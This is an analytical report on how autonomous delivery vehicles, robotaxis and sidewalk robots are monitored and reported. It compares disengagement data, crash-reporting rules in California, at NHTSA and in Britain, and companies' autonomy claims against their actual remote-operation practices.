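| Nuro, 2024 | 210,544 | 103 | 2,044 |
| Nuro, 2025 | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |
| Waymo, 2025 | about 3.35 million | 174 | 19,234 |
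| Zoox, 2025 | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |

A headline from Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group that opposes a ballot measure by Nuro's partner, Uber, misreads an average when it claims that Nuro could not go 700 miles without human intervention. If disengagements came at random at Nuro's rate, about a third of the gaps between them would be longer than 700 miles.

The threefold rise in Nuro's rate is still too large to be chance. Worse software would explain it, but so would harder streets or a new vehicle, and Nuro was preparing a robotaxi service with Uber at the time. The totals alone don't show which explanation is right. California has no such figures for heavy autonomous trucks because it banned them from its roads until April 2026.

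Waymo's figures over several years are even harder to take at face value. It drove 13,219 miles per disengagement in 2019 (Claims Journal, 2020) and 29,945 in the 2020 reporting year (Crowe, 2021). The 2025 figure is about a third lower than the 2020 one. Reporting rules are a more likely reason for the drop than worse software, because Waymo has put thousands of driverless cars into service since 2020. Companies do not have to report disengagements in vehicles with a deployment permit, so as Waymo moved its routine driving into commercial service, the miles it still classed as testing were probably the difficult ones.

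The reports have other known faults. Each company decides for itself what counts as a disengagement, as The Robot Report notes. Companies leave out tests on private roads, in other states and in simulation, as well as tests of any system below Level 3. *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles* (Goytia, 2026) found that Tesla reported no autonomous test miles in California for the sixth year running, so its lack of reported disengagements is easy to mistake for a clean record. By 2020 several developers were questioning the data's value. Newspapers and campaigners still compared companies every year, although the California DMV warns that it did not design the reports for that purpose.

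### What California requires instead

The rules that California adopted in April 2026 abolish disengagement reports. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that they "did not provide meaningful safety insights", since they mixed real failures with routine and precautionary takeovers. Companies now have to report:

- system failures that make a test driver take over, where a malfunction or degradation stops the ADS from driving reliably;
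- immobilizations, in which a driverless vehicle gets stuck and needs manual intervention;
- hard braking during tests;
- crashes, and the miles driven in testing and deployment;
- notices that police officers issue when an autonomous vehicle breaks a traffic law.

Some of these duties take effect in stages, and they vary with the permit and with whether the vehicle needs a driver, according to Inside Global Tech.

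The mileage requirement is a clear improvement because it includes commercial service as well as testing. The definition of a system failure is more doubtful. Developers asked for it to avoid reporting harmless takeovers, which is reasonable, but it may also exclude some takeovers that prevented a crash. When software fails to detect a pedestrian, every component may be working as designed, so a company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. If the safety driver brakes in time, the company could then class this as a precautionary takeover, which it need not report.

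Hard-braking reports could fill part of that gap. A company must report an event if the vehicle brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 m/s (about 7 mph), but only on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or higher. A grocery van that stays on 25 mph streets could brake hard for children every day without the company having to report it. On faster roads, cautious software that brakes for shadows would look worse in the reports than software that brakes late, although unnecessary hard braking can also endanger the car behind.

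None of the listed measures counts requests for remote assistance. The department's examples of manual intervention for an immobilization are a person driving the vehicle away and, if the vehicle has no manual controls, help from a remote driver. A van that requested remote advice at every corner and always received it could have no reported failures or immobilizations.

### Federal crash reports

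For most of the United States, the main public record is the one NHTSA has collected since 2021. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on June 16, 2025, and applies for three years to the companies on an attached list. A company must report a crash on a public road if the automated driving system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

The reporting deadline depends on how serious the crash is. The company has five days if anyone dies or goes to a hospital for treatment, an airbag inflates, a vehicle needs towing, or a vehicle strikes a vulnerable road user (a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or person in a wheelchair). For property damage above $1,000, the report is due by the 15th of the following month. Crashes with less damage must be reported only if the company's vehicle was the only one involved or if it struck something.

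Earlier versions of NHTSA's crash-reporting rule required a report of any crash involving an automated driving system (ADS), according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). The June 2025 change mainly excluded minor crashes in which another vehicle hits the automated one. If 30 of the 100 crashes a company reported each year were of this kind, its total would fall to 70 under the new rule, even if just as many crashes occurred. Excluding these crashes is defensible because they reveal little about the software, but comparing totals from before and after the change requires removing them from the older figures.

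NHTSA warns that its charts may count one crash twice when two companies report it and the agency cannot match their reports. According to a later version of NHTSA's data page, companies have also classified Level 2 systems as ADS and ADS as Level 2. Companies must report even unverified allegations, which is sensible for an early-warning system but means the reports are not a reliable list of confirmed crashes. Most importantly, the order does not require companies to report mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone.

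Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain (ODD), and the written description of the crash. Outsiders need all three to understand why a crash happened. Without the version, they cannot tell whether an update fixed the fault. The description can be the only part of a report that shows a person was driving, as in some crashes of Tesla vehicles that were being driven remotely.

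The definition of a crash also leaves gaps, because it requires a physical impact with another road user or with property. In Tallinn, the bus hit the delivery robot. If the bus had stopped just short, its passengers would still have fallen, but the incident would not have been a crash under the American definition. The 30-second limit also excludes some crashes involving stopped vehicles. If a van parks itself in a bad place and its ADS switches off, the order does not cover a crash in which a car runs into the van a minute later.

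Sidewalk robots appear to fall outside the crash-reporting order. It defines a motor vehicle as one made primarily for use on public roads, which does not fit a robot made for sidewalks. The list attached to the order includes the delivery-vehicle developers Nuro, Clevon, Gatik and Udelv, but not Serve, Coco or Starship, so these three have no duty to report. When one of their robots hits a person or a bus shelter, whether the public hears about it depends on city rules, the company, the police or a bystander's recording.

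### Incident reports in Britain

Britain's pilot scheme requires operators of driverless vehicles to notify officials of safety occurrences, such as traffic offenses as well as collisions, within 24 hours. Operators must then submit a fuller report within 30 days, followed by periodic reports at intervals that officials set case by case, according to Jones Day. For a cyberattack, the initial report is due within 72 hours.

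Passenger services have extra reporting duties that come closer to recording what supervision prevents. The Department for Transport asks operators to report within 24 hours any "dangerous occurrence that did not cause harm" but could reasonably have led to a collision or an injury. Operators must also report a vehicle that fails to reach its minimal risk condition. But these duties come with the passenger permit, which a grocery van does not need. Whether the van's operator has to report a near miss depends on the conditions in its vehicle special order.

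| | Events to report | First deadline | Mileage |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA order | Crashes with the ADS engaged in the previous 30 seconds | 5 days if serious | Not required |
| California, 2026 rules | Crashes, system failures, immobilizations, some hard braking, police notices | Varies | Required |
| British pilots, all vehicles | Safety occurrences, including collisions and traffic offenses | 24 hours | Set case by case |
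| British pilots, passenger permit | Also near misses and failed safe stops | 24 hours for near misses | Operators must monitor it |

British incident reports go to the Vehicle Certification Agency and the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, whereas NHTSA publishes the reports it receives, with any redactions. Although British officials may know more about a pilot than American officials do, the British public may know less than the American public. That could change once the Automated Vehicles Act is fully in force, which the government expects in late 2027. Section 38 of the Act requires the transport secretary to assess the performance of the self-driving fleet every year, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles statement of safety principles consultation*.

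These pilot duties all concern vehicles without a safety driver. For trials with one, the Department for Transport's 2023 code encourages companies to share information that could improve safety.

### Crashes that a supervisor prevented

When a safety driver brakes in time, there is no crash to report. This makes it very hard to predict from a supervised trial how the same vehicles would perform alone. Leaving aside crashes that supervisors cause, the relationship is

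observed crash rate = c × m

where c is the rate at which the vehicles would crash without a supervisor, and m is the share of those crashes that the supervisor fails to prevent. Suppose a trial has one crash in 200,000 km. If its safety drivers miss 5% of the dangerous errors, the vehicles alone would crash once every 10,000 km. If they miss half, the vehicles alone would crash once every 100,000 km. The crash record is identical in both cases, and nothing in it reveals m.

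Supervisors also cause crashes that an unsupervised fleet would avoid, as the remote drivers in Tesla's reports did. A supervised record can therefore be worse than driverless performance would be, though for immature software it is usually much better.

Near misses sometimes become known only because someone describes them. Krister Kalda of Tallinn University of Technology worked some days as a safety operator in Estonian shuttle trials. In ERR News' *Driverless buses feel safer after passengers try them, Estonian thesis finds*, he recalls that a bus turned from a park path onto a larger road, where a speeding car nearly hit it. In the same park, falling leaves made the bus brake suddenly. Neither event would appear in a crash count, but a company would need to understand both before removing its safety operators.

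Counting takeovers does not solve the problem either. Safety drivers tend to take over early, so most takeovers probably prevent nothing.

### Replaying takeovers in simulation

To find out which takeovers prevented a crash, developers use counterfactual simulation, which estimates what would have happened if nobody had taken over. If a safety driver brakes for a pedestrian in front of the grocery van, the engineers would go through roughly these steps:

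1. They retrieve the van's recording of the street, the pedestrian's movements and its own planned path.
2. They rebuild the scene in a simulator, up to the moment just before the driver braked.
3. They let the software keep driving, with the same version that was in the van.
4. They decide how the pedestrian and other road users would have moved, either by repeating their recorded movements or by using a model of how people react.
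5. They check whether the van hits anyone, and at what speed.

In 2020, Waymo published an analysis of more than six million miles driven around Phoenix, nearly all of them with a trained operator behind the wheel. Waymo counted 18 actual contacts, some of them very minor, and its simulations predicted another 29 if the operators had not taken over. Counting only the actual contacts would have left out more than 60% of the combined total.

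The method is far better than ignoring takeovers, but its fourth step relies heavily on guesswork. After the takeover, the recording shows how people behaved around a van that was braking. A pedestrian who kept walking because the van slowed down might have jumped back if it had not. If the engineers repeat the recorded movements in the simulation, they will predict some collisions that the pedestrian would have avoided, but if they give the simulated pedestrian quick reflexes, they will miss some that would have happened. If people would have avoided ten of Waymo's 29 predicted contacts, its total would have been 37 instead of 47.

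A simulation of what would have happened without the takeover becomes less certain with every second it covers. Simulating the last half second before an impact is fairly dependable, but when a driver takes over five seconds early, engineers have to assume how traffic would have behaved for all five. Early takeovers therefore make a trial safer but also harder to learn from.

Perception errors are also difficult to reproduce in simulation. If the van missed the pedestrian because of glare on a wet road, and engineers replace the camera images with a clean artificial scene, the software may detect the pedestrian and stop. The engineers would then wrongly record the takeover as unnecessary. Replaying the original recordings avoids this at first, but once the simulated van takes a different path, the software needs camera views that nobody recorded.

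Replays also cover only hazards that led to a takeover. If the safety driver and the software both miss a cyclist who swerves out of the way, there is no takeover to replay. A van waiting for remote assistance would have stayed where it was if nobody had answered, so engineers would have to estimate how long it would have blocked the street and what that would have caused.

Only the developer has the recordings, the software and the simulator, so outsiders cannot repeat the exercise. An auditor could still ask for a random sample of takeovers, choose the assumptions about pedestrians, and see how much the number of predicted crashes changes.

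### Sidewalk robots and Chicago's complaints

City pilots could collect data that national regulators do not, but Chicago's experience is not encouraging. Two city departments are running a pilot until May 2027, under which the city licensed Coco in November 2024 and Serve launched in September 2025. The transportation department, one of the two, said it was assessing whether robots could safely replace vehicle trips "without inconveniencing other sidewalk users", according to CBS News' *Chicago Ald. Daniel La Spata seeks feedback about rolling delivery robots*.

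Chicago keeps records of individual incidents, such as the robots that people tipped over in December 2025. But it had published no totals for complaints, near misses or collisions when the two bus shelters broke in March 2026, according to IBTimes Singapore. That article is carelessly written elsewhere, so its claim needs some caution. The claim is consistent with what Alderman Daniel La Spata told The Spokesman-Review, which was that he doubted there was always "an accurate accounting of the impacts and the benefits".

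Josh Robertson, who started a petition against the robots, told CBS News that it had brought in hundreds of incident reports. La Spata surveyed residents about expanding the pilot and received more than 750 responses. CBS News' *Chicago delivery robot pilot program expansion opposed by majority of Lakeview East* reports that nearly 84% of respondents strongly disagreed with sharing the sidewalks with the robots. The petition and survey are good evidence that many people are annoyed, and La Spata was entitled to act on that, but they are weak evidence of how often robots cause harm. People who dislike the robots are more likely to sign or reply, and one incident may appear in several complaints. The number of complaints will also grow when a crash makes the news or when companies add robots, even if each robot behaves as before.

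Complaints can also undercount problems. The California Assembly Transportation Committee quotes a warning that many people who see a robotaxi fail in San Francisco would not think of calling 911. The reports that did come in clustered downtown and on streets with transit or bike routes, which may partly reflect where the cars drove and where there were witnesses. Similarly, a wheelchair user who finds a delivery robot on a curb ramp may take another route without reporting it.

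Crash records miss some failures. One morning at the end of August 2026, a cluster of Coco robots blocked a Chicago sidewalk, and a runner filmed them. Coco told ABC7 that an error had made several robots reroute at once as they left their station (*Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'*, 2026). There was apparently no collision and nobody was hurt, so neither a crash count nor a total of completed deliveries would include the incident.

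To answer its own question about inconvenience, Chicago would need to know how far robots travel in each ward, how often and for how long they block a sidewalk or curb ramp, and how often staff have to move them. The companies should be able to get most of this from the robots' location data and control-room logs. It is harder to establish whether the robots replace vehicle trips, because one can't tell from a completed delivery whether the meal would otherwise have gone by car or bicycle.

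## Autonomy claims compared with actual operation

Crash counts and autonomy rates rarely show who was driving on a given trip. It is more useful to ask what the company claimed, who could control the vehicle and from where, how often they did so, and what the vehicle would have done without them.

### Groceries by remote control in Leuven

In February 2026 the Belgian retailer Colruyt was preparing to deliver groceries in Leuven with "unmanned, self-driving electric vehicles" (Van Rompaey, 2026, *Colruyt to deliver groceries using driverless vehicles in Leuven*). Its online service, Collect&Go, planned to run the trial from mid-May through August with the Clevon 1, a 2.5-meter vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals. electrive's *Online supermarket tests autonomous delivery vehicles in Belgium* (2026) called the vehicle "fully driverless". The Clevon 1 carries orders for two customers at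 a time, at up to 25 km/h.

Six weeks before deliveries were due to begin, Collect&Go's managing director, Tom De Prater, said that an operator in Kessel-Lo, a district of Leuven, would control the vehicle using its camera images, "like a live PlayStation game" (Neerman, 2026, *Colruyt is rolling out a driverless delivery vehicle in Leuven*). He added that the vehicle could technically drive itself but that the permit did not allow it.

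On that account, a person was to drive the whole way. The operator's input goes to the steering and brakes, so this is remote driving under the test Shi and colleagues propose. The vehicle also has cameras and radar that detect obstacles. If the software only warned the operator or braked in an emergency, SAE would put these trips at Level 0, the same as an ordinary car with automatic emergency braking. A Level 4 system keeps its level when a test driver supervises it, but that rule applies when the system drives and the person watches, so it would not cover Collect&Go's trips.

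Other descriptions of the trial were much less clear. An early version of RetailDetail's *Colruyt stuurt onbemand bezorgwagentje in Leuven de baan op* said a remote operator continuously followed the vehicle. The updated version on RetailDetail's Dutch site said the operator steered it. Logistics Manager's *Collect&Go pilots autonomous EV for urban grocery deliveries* described the vehicle in the same sentence as "remotely operated" and as having "autonomous navigation". De Prater's account deserves the most weight, since he ran the service and had no obvious reason to understate what the vehicle could do.

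The mixed wording goes back to Colruyt's first trial of a Clevon vehicle, in Londerzeel in 2022. FreshPlaza wrote in *Collect&Go (Colruyt) tests self-driving vehicle for grocery delivery*, "Remotely controlled, the self-driving vehicle took to public roads". The vehicle combined teleoperation with an autopilot, according to Baker (2022) in *Colruyt Group tests unmanned vehicle on public roads in Belgium*, so "remotely controlled" and "self-driving" could both be true at different moments.

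De Prater's claim about the permit is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The Londerzeel vehicle covered more than 2,000 km on public roads without incident, and RetailDetail's *Positieve evaluatie voor onbemand bezorgwagentje Collect&Go* reported that the retailer judged the trial a success. By the rule of three, 2,000 km without an incident is still compatible with a rate of one incident every 667 km. The trial also used remote control, so the record partly reflects the operators' work. Londerzeel began with a fixed 4 km route, and software that can handle that may not be able to handle Leuven, where the vehicle was to reach any address inside the ring road apart from the pedestrian zone.

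Belgium's federal mobility ministry issued the permit, and the research organization Vias and the Agency for Roads and Traffic contributed to the safety analyses, according to newmobility.news' *From test to traffic* (2026). A permit that forbids autonomous driving may reflect cautious rules, or it may mean that the company had not convinced the officials, and De Prater's remark is consistent with both explanations.

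*Self-driving Colruyt vans deliver groceries in Leuven* (newmobility.news, 2026) reports that the telecom company Telenet upgraded its 5G network in Leuven so that the vehicles would not suddenly stop. This suggests that a vehicle stops where it is when it loses its connection to the operator. That is tolerable at 25 km/h on a city street, but the vehicle could block a narrow lane, and a field crew can't simply get in and drive it away.

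A summer of deliveries could show whether customers like the service, but not whether the vehicle can drive itself, because the software was not driving. To test that, Clevon would have to run its software in the background and compare the software's decisions with the operator's, or get a permit that lets the software drive.

The trial also saved little labor while it ran. One person drove one vehicle, as in an ordinary van, and customers paid the same €7 as for delivery by a private driver. De Prater hoped that one operator might later manage several vehicles. In 2022, according to Baker, Clevon had hoped for five to ten per operator. If operators still steered through the hard parts, the software would have to drive at least 80% of the time with five vehicles per operator, and at least 90% with ten. Both figures assume that no two vehicles ever need the operator at once.

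### The safety driver in Bochum

The German supermarket chain Rewe made a more modest claim, calling the van in its six-month Bochum trial "highly automated." It also described the trial as the first of its kind in German food retail. EVMagz reports that the van, a Volkswagen ID. Buzz with software from the Swiss start-up Loxo, drives itself on delivery routes while a safety driver monitors it from on board. EVMagz links the van to Level 4 automation and adds that such vehicles could eventually run without a safety officer.

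The van's description matches its operation fairly well. The software drives, a safety driver can take over at once, and no one claims otherwise. But EVMagz does not report how often the safety driver takes over, so readers cannot tell whether the van can nearly manage alone or needs frequent intervention.

The safety driver also carries the groceries to the customer's door. This makes supervision cheap during the trial, since Rewe would have to pay somebody to carry the crates anyway. But even if the software improved until the van never needed a takeover, Rewe would have to make customers come to the curb, as Collect&Go does, or keep paying a courier to ride along. The courier might work faster by sorting the next order while the van drove, but a safety driver who did that would not be watching the road.

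A passenger shuttle in Leuven, run by the Flemish transport company De Lijn, provides the kind of figure missing in Bochum. *Des bus autonomes en circulation à Louvain*, by Dufrane, Van Hoobrouck and Paciarelli, quotes a driver on board who expected to step in "perhaps once or twice a day". The 4 km route takes 18 minutes, so eight hours of nonstop running would cover about 107 km. The driver would then act once every 53 to 107 km, and more often per kilometer if the shuttle spends time waiting at the terminus. This is one employee's guess and may include trivial interventions, but it is more than any of the seven American companies would tell Senator Markey.

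De Lijn planned to later move its driver from the front to a rear seat. The driver would then become an onboard observer, unless the rear seat has its own controls. Passengers would still see a member of staff, but that person might no longer be able to brake for a cyclist.

### The Brussels RoboVans

On November 30, 2026, Brussels began a twelve-month trial of two electric vans from the Chinese company Neolix. The vans are to deliver parcels and collect household waste along a route of about 2 km from a depot near Midi station to the city center. Neolix (2026) described them in its September announcement as "L4" vehicles. Ville de Bruxelles' *Camionnettes autonomes pour la logistique urbaine* makes a stronger claim, that the vans travel "sans intervention humaine" (without human intervention).

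The same page says that an operator in a remote control center supervises the vans' movements and can intervene if necessary. Infobae's *Bruselas prueba furgonetas autónomas para repartir paquetes y recoger basura* (2026) also reports, from the city's statement, that this supervision is permanent. The two descriptions are compatible if the city means that the vans need no intervention in normal operation, but a resident who read only the first would reasonably conclude that nobody was supervising the vans.

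The city does not specify what "intervene" covers. The operator might steer a van, stop it or only suggest a path, and each requires a different connection and different training. The city's partners are Neolix, the local logistics organization STALEM and the consultancy Espaces-Mobilités, but the city does not say who employs the operator or where the control center is.

The vans had barely started operating when the city published its description. According to The Brussels Times, they were to spend the first two weeks mapping the route, then several weeks being tested in traffic in late December and January. The phrase "without human intervention" therefore described how the vans are meant to run. During the traffic tests, the operator will probably act as a remote safety driver, watching for pedestrians that the software has missed. When both vans are moving, a single operator could watch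 each of them only half the time.

The Brussels trial is also relevant to De Prater's complaint about the Leuven permit, because Neolix applied to the same federal ministry for its test permit. If the ministry has allowed the Brussels vans to drive themselves under supervision, as the city's description implies, then Belgium does not forbid supervised self-driving in principle. The routes may explain the difference. A fixed 2 km route is a far smaller operational design domain (ODD) than every street inside Leuven's ring road, and it leaves officials much less to check. Neolix may also have offered better evidence, or the ministry may have relaxed its approach within the year.

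### Sidewalk robots

In January 2022 Serve announced that its robots had begun to make some deliveries at Level 4, meaning without human intervention in designated areas. Its annual report also describes a role for remote supervisors. Both statements can be true, since Level 4 allows remote help, and a robot may drive itself in one neighborhood and need a person in the next. But "some deliveries" and "designated areas" don't specify how many trips qualified, so the announcement would be accurate whether the share was 5% or 95%. An investor would need to know the share of trips that robots complete alone, and whether a supervisor was watching during those trips.

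Coco has been more open about its use of human pilots. It began with remotely piloted robots, and in April 2025 its pilots were still driving the hardest parts of the trip. An accurate description of this service would include the share of the trip that pilots drive. A robot could cover 90% of the distance by itself while a pilot handled every road crossing, where most of the danger is.

Starship's target of more than 99% autonomy fits its staffing much better. The company says that nobody monitors each robot constantly, and its robots cross roads by themselves. The collision in Tallinn supports the claim, because the robot apparently drove onto the crossing on its own. Autonomy in this sense does not guarantee safety, since a company could raise its autonomy rate by withdrawing people from the places where they prevent crashes.

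In the late 2010s, Kiwibot delivered meals around the University of California, Berkeley, with small robots that many customers thought were self-driving. The San Francisco Chronicle reported in 2019 that workers in Colombia set waypoints for the robots every five to ten seconds, and that each worker could handle up to three robots. At that rate, a 15-minute delivery took 90 to 180 human instructions. The robots steered themselves between waypoints and used sensors to avoid obstacles. Kiwibot called this arrangement "parallel autonomy".

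### Trucks and robotaxis with nobody on board

In April 2026 Bot Auto, a Houston company that develops self-driving trucks, completed a run that it described as having no driver, no observer and no remote operator. This claim is stronger than a Level 4 label and easier to check, because it concerns a particular trip. If the claim is true, no one intervened, and the trip shows how the truck performed without human help.

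The claim that the truck had no "remote operator" is still open to interpretation. It certainly rules out someone steering from a desk, but it may or may not rule out someone who could respond to the truck's requests for guidance or order it to stop. A field crew could also have been waiting nearby. The drive would be no less impressive if these people did nothing, but a truck that can request help is different from one that cannot. One run is also very little evidence of safety. Even if the truck had covered 600 miles without a crash, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its crash rate at one every 200 miles.

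A developer may put a person in the cab for reasons other than distrust of its software. Aurora removed the driver when it started its driverless service between Dallas and Houston at the beginning of May 2025. Later that month, it put an observer in the driver's seat at the request of PACCAR, the truck's manufacturer, which was concerned about prototype parts in the vehicle. Aurora said that the observer would not drive and that the system remained responsible for everything, including pulling over.

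That may well be true, but the observer limits what outsiders can learn from the trips. Someone behind the wheel of a 36-tonne truck who sees a collision coming would probably take the controls. Miles with an observer are therefore weaker evidence of driverless performance than miles with an empty cab, unless Aurora can show from its logs that the observer never touched the controls. Aurora also has remote assistants who advise its trucks, and it refused to tell Markey how often they do so.

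When Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, an employee sat in the passenger seat of each car. In January 2026 its chief executive, Elon Musk, announced the first rides with no safety monitor in the car. Electrek reported that the monitors had moved to cars that followed behind. Musk's statement was literally true, but many listeners would have concluded that nobody was supervising the car from nearby.

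How much a monitor can do depends on where they sit. A monitor in the passenger seat can see what is directly ahead and may have a button that stops the car. A monitor in a following car can see the road, but not anything the first car blocks from view, such as a child stepping off the curb in front of it. Without a wireless link to the first car's brakes, they can only help after a crash. Tesla's remote staff could also drive a stuck car at up to 10 mph. None of the other six companies told Markey that their staff do this.

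### The cases side by side

The table describes each operation at the date given. "Not disclosed" means that the operator's statements described above contain no figure or explanation.

| Case | Claim | Who could act, and from where | How often they acted | Without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect&Go, Leuven, 2026 | "Self-driving"; capable of driving itself | Remote driver in Kessel-Lo | Throughout each trip | Probably stops where it is |
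| Rewe and Loxo, Bochum | "Highly automated" | Safety driver on board | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Neolix, Brussels, from November 2026 | "L4"; no human intervention | Operator in a remote control center | Trial only just begun | Not disclosed |
| Serve, since 2022 | Some deliveries at Level 4 | Remote supervisors | Not disclosed | Meant to drive alone in designated areas |
| Coco, April 2025 | Robot handles basic navigation | Remote pilots | At busy crossings, construction zones and some drop-offs; rate not disclosed | Not disclosed |
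| Starship | Aims for over 99% autonomy | Back-office staff, who can take control | Not disclosed | Drives on unless it detects a problem |
| Kiwibot, 2019 | "Parallel autonomy" | Workers in Colombia | Every 5–10 seconds | Not disclosed |
| Bot Auto, April 2026 | No driver, observer or remote operator | Nobody in those three roles | Never, if the claim is right | Completed the run |
| Aurora, May 2025 | Driverless; observer does not drive | Observer in the driver's seat; remote assistants | Refused to disclose remote help | Meant to pull over by itself |
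| Tesla, Austin, 2026 | No monitor in the car | Staff in following cars; remote staff who can drive | Refused to disclose remote help | In one case, stayed put until a remote driver took over |

### Whether remote help undermines a Level 4 claim

Developers argue that giving a van advice does not count as driving it. An assistant who tells the van that the truck ahead is parked performs neither the driving task nor the fallback. If nobody answers, the van waits and its deliveries are late. On this view, the number of requests does not affect the van's level of automation, just as the number of times a taxi driver phones the dispatcher does not affect who is driving the taxi.

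Critics reply that a vehicle that needs human help to get through an ordinary day is not autonomous in any sense that matters to the public. Markey's staff saw the companies' dependence on remote assistants as a reason to doubt their claims. There is no serious dispute that the vehicles need help. *Interviewing stakeholders on the teleoperation of last-mile delivery*, a study of how to design controls for remote operators, predicts that urban delivery robots will "frequently encounter situations beyond their capabilities" for the foreseeable future.

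The developers are right that a vehicle's level depends on what happens when help does not come. One hypothetical van requests advice 40 times a day, and pulls over and waits if nobody answers. Another needs a person only once a month, but on that occasion it is heading for a pedestrian and the person has to brake. Only the first van could be Level 4, even though it uses 1,200 times as much help.

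Critics are right that a vehicle's automation level leaves out a great deal. A company can accurately describe a van as "autonomous" under its level, but a retailer that buys it expecting to cut staff will be disappointed if it often needs remote help. Such a van also depends on the network and on the people who answer its requests. During a power cut in San Francisco, Waymo's cars blocked intersections while waiting for confirmation, as designed. A city can use the frequency of these requests to estimate how much disruption to expect when nobody answers.

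Even on its own terms, the developers' argument fails if a vehicle takes too much advice. SAE's 2021 definition describes remote assistance as event-driven help for a system that meets a situation it cannot manage. Kiwibot's waypoints don't fit that description, because they arrived every few seconds whether or not anything unusual had happened. Planning maneuvers is part of the driving task, and the workers in Colombia did much of that planning. Under the test Shi and colleagues propose, the workers were still assisting, because their input went into the planning software. SAE's definition gives the more sensible result in this case.

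Both sides also tend to overlook the harder problem of bad advice. A vehicle may be safe while it waits for help and become dangerous when somebody gives it bad advice, as happened with the Waymo car at the school bus in Austin. A company therefore needs to show how its vehicles handle bad advice, as well as that they stop safely when help fails.

In any given case, a few facts from the control-room logs would settle most of the argument:

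- **Unprompted actions.** If staff often stop a vehicle that has not asked for help, they are guarding against errors the software does not detect. The operation is then a supervised test, whatever level its developer intends.
- **Unanswered requests.** The log should show whether the vehicle pulled over, stopped in a traffic lane or carried on.
- **The use of the input.** The log should show whether staff advised the vehicle or controlled its steering and brakes.
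- **Requests per trip and per kilometer.** These do not determine the level, but they show how much human work the service needs.
- **Wrong answers.** The company should count how many it received, how many the vehicle rejected, and what happened after the rest.

An auditor who could see only one of these figures should probably choose the number of unprompted supervisor actions. A vehicle that never requests help could look fully autonomous even if a supervisor at a desk brakes for it twice a day. Bochum and Brussels could both publish this number, since each assigns a person to watch the vans.

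### False claims, loose words and strict permits

Few of these claims are plainly false. It would be false to say that the Leuven vehicle was driving itself on its deliveries, because De Prater said that a person was driving it and that the permit allowed nothing else. Belgium's mobility minister, Jean-Luc Crucke, came close to saying this when he praised the project as an example of "autonomous mobility", according to EVMagz. He may have meant where the technology is heading, but the vehicle he was launching was the wrong example because a person was driving it.

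Loose wording causes more of the confusion. "Unmanned" means only that nobody is on board. "Driverless" ought to mean that nobody is driving, but people also use it for a vehicle whose driver is at a desk. "Supervised" covers both an operator who watches and one who steers, which is how two versions of one article about Leuven could give such different impressions. A company can avoid most of this confusion by saying what the operator does and where, for example "an operator in Kessel-Lo steers the vehicle". Collect&Go gave these details when a journalist asked, and could easily have included them in the first announcement.

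Statements of design intent are harder to fault, since SAE lets a developer assign a level before the system is ready. "L4" in Brussels, "highly automated" in Bochum and Starship's 99% all at least partly describe an aim. Stating an aim in the present tense is a problem because it presents the aim as an existing capability. On November 30, it would have been accurate to write that the Brussels vans "will travel without routine human intervention if the tests succeed", but nobody could yet know whether they "travel without human intervention".

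A strict permit can make capable software look worse than it is, and companies can fairly point this out. Sweden, for example, required safety drivers on self-driving shuttles but has let delivery robots travel unaccompanied. This difference reflects how dangerous each vehicle is at least as much as how good its software is.

But a company whose software is not good enough could give the same excuse, so the excuse needs independent support, which the authority that issued the permit can provide. If Belgium's mobility ministry published its conditions for Leuven and Brussels and its reasons for them, anyone could see whether it had ruled out autonomous driving in Leuven because of the law, the streets or the vehicle.
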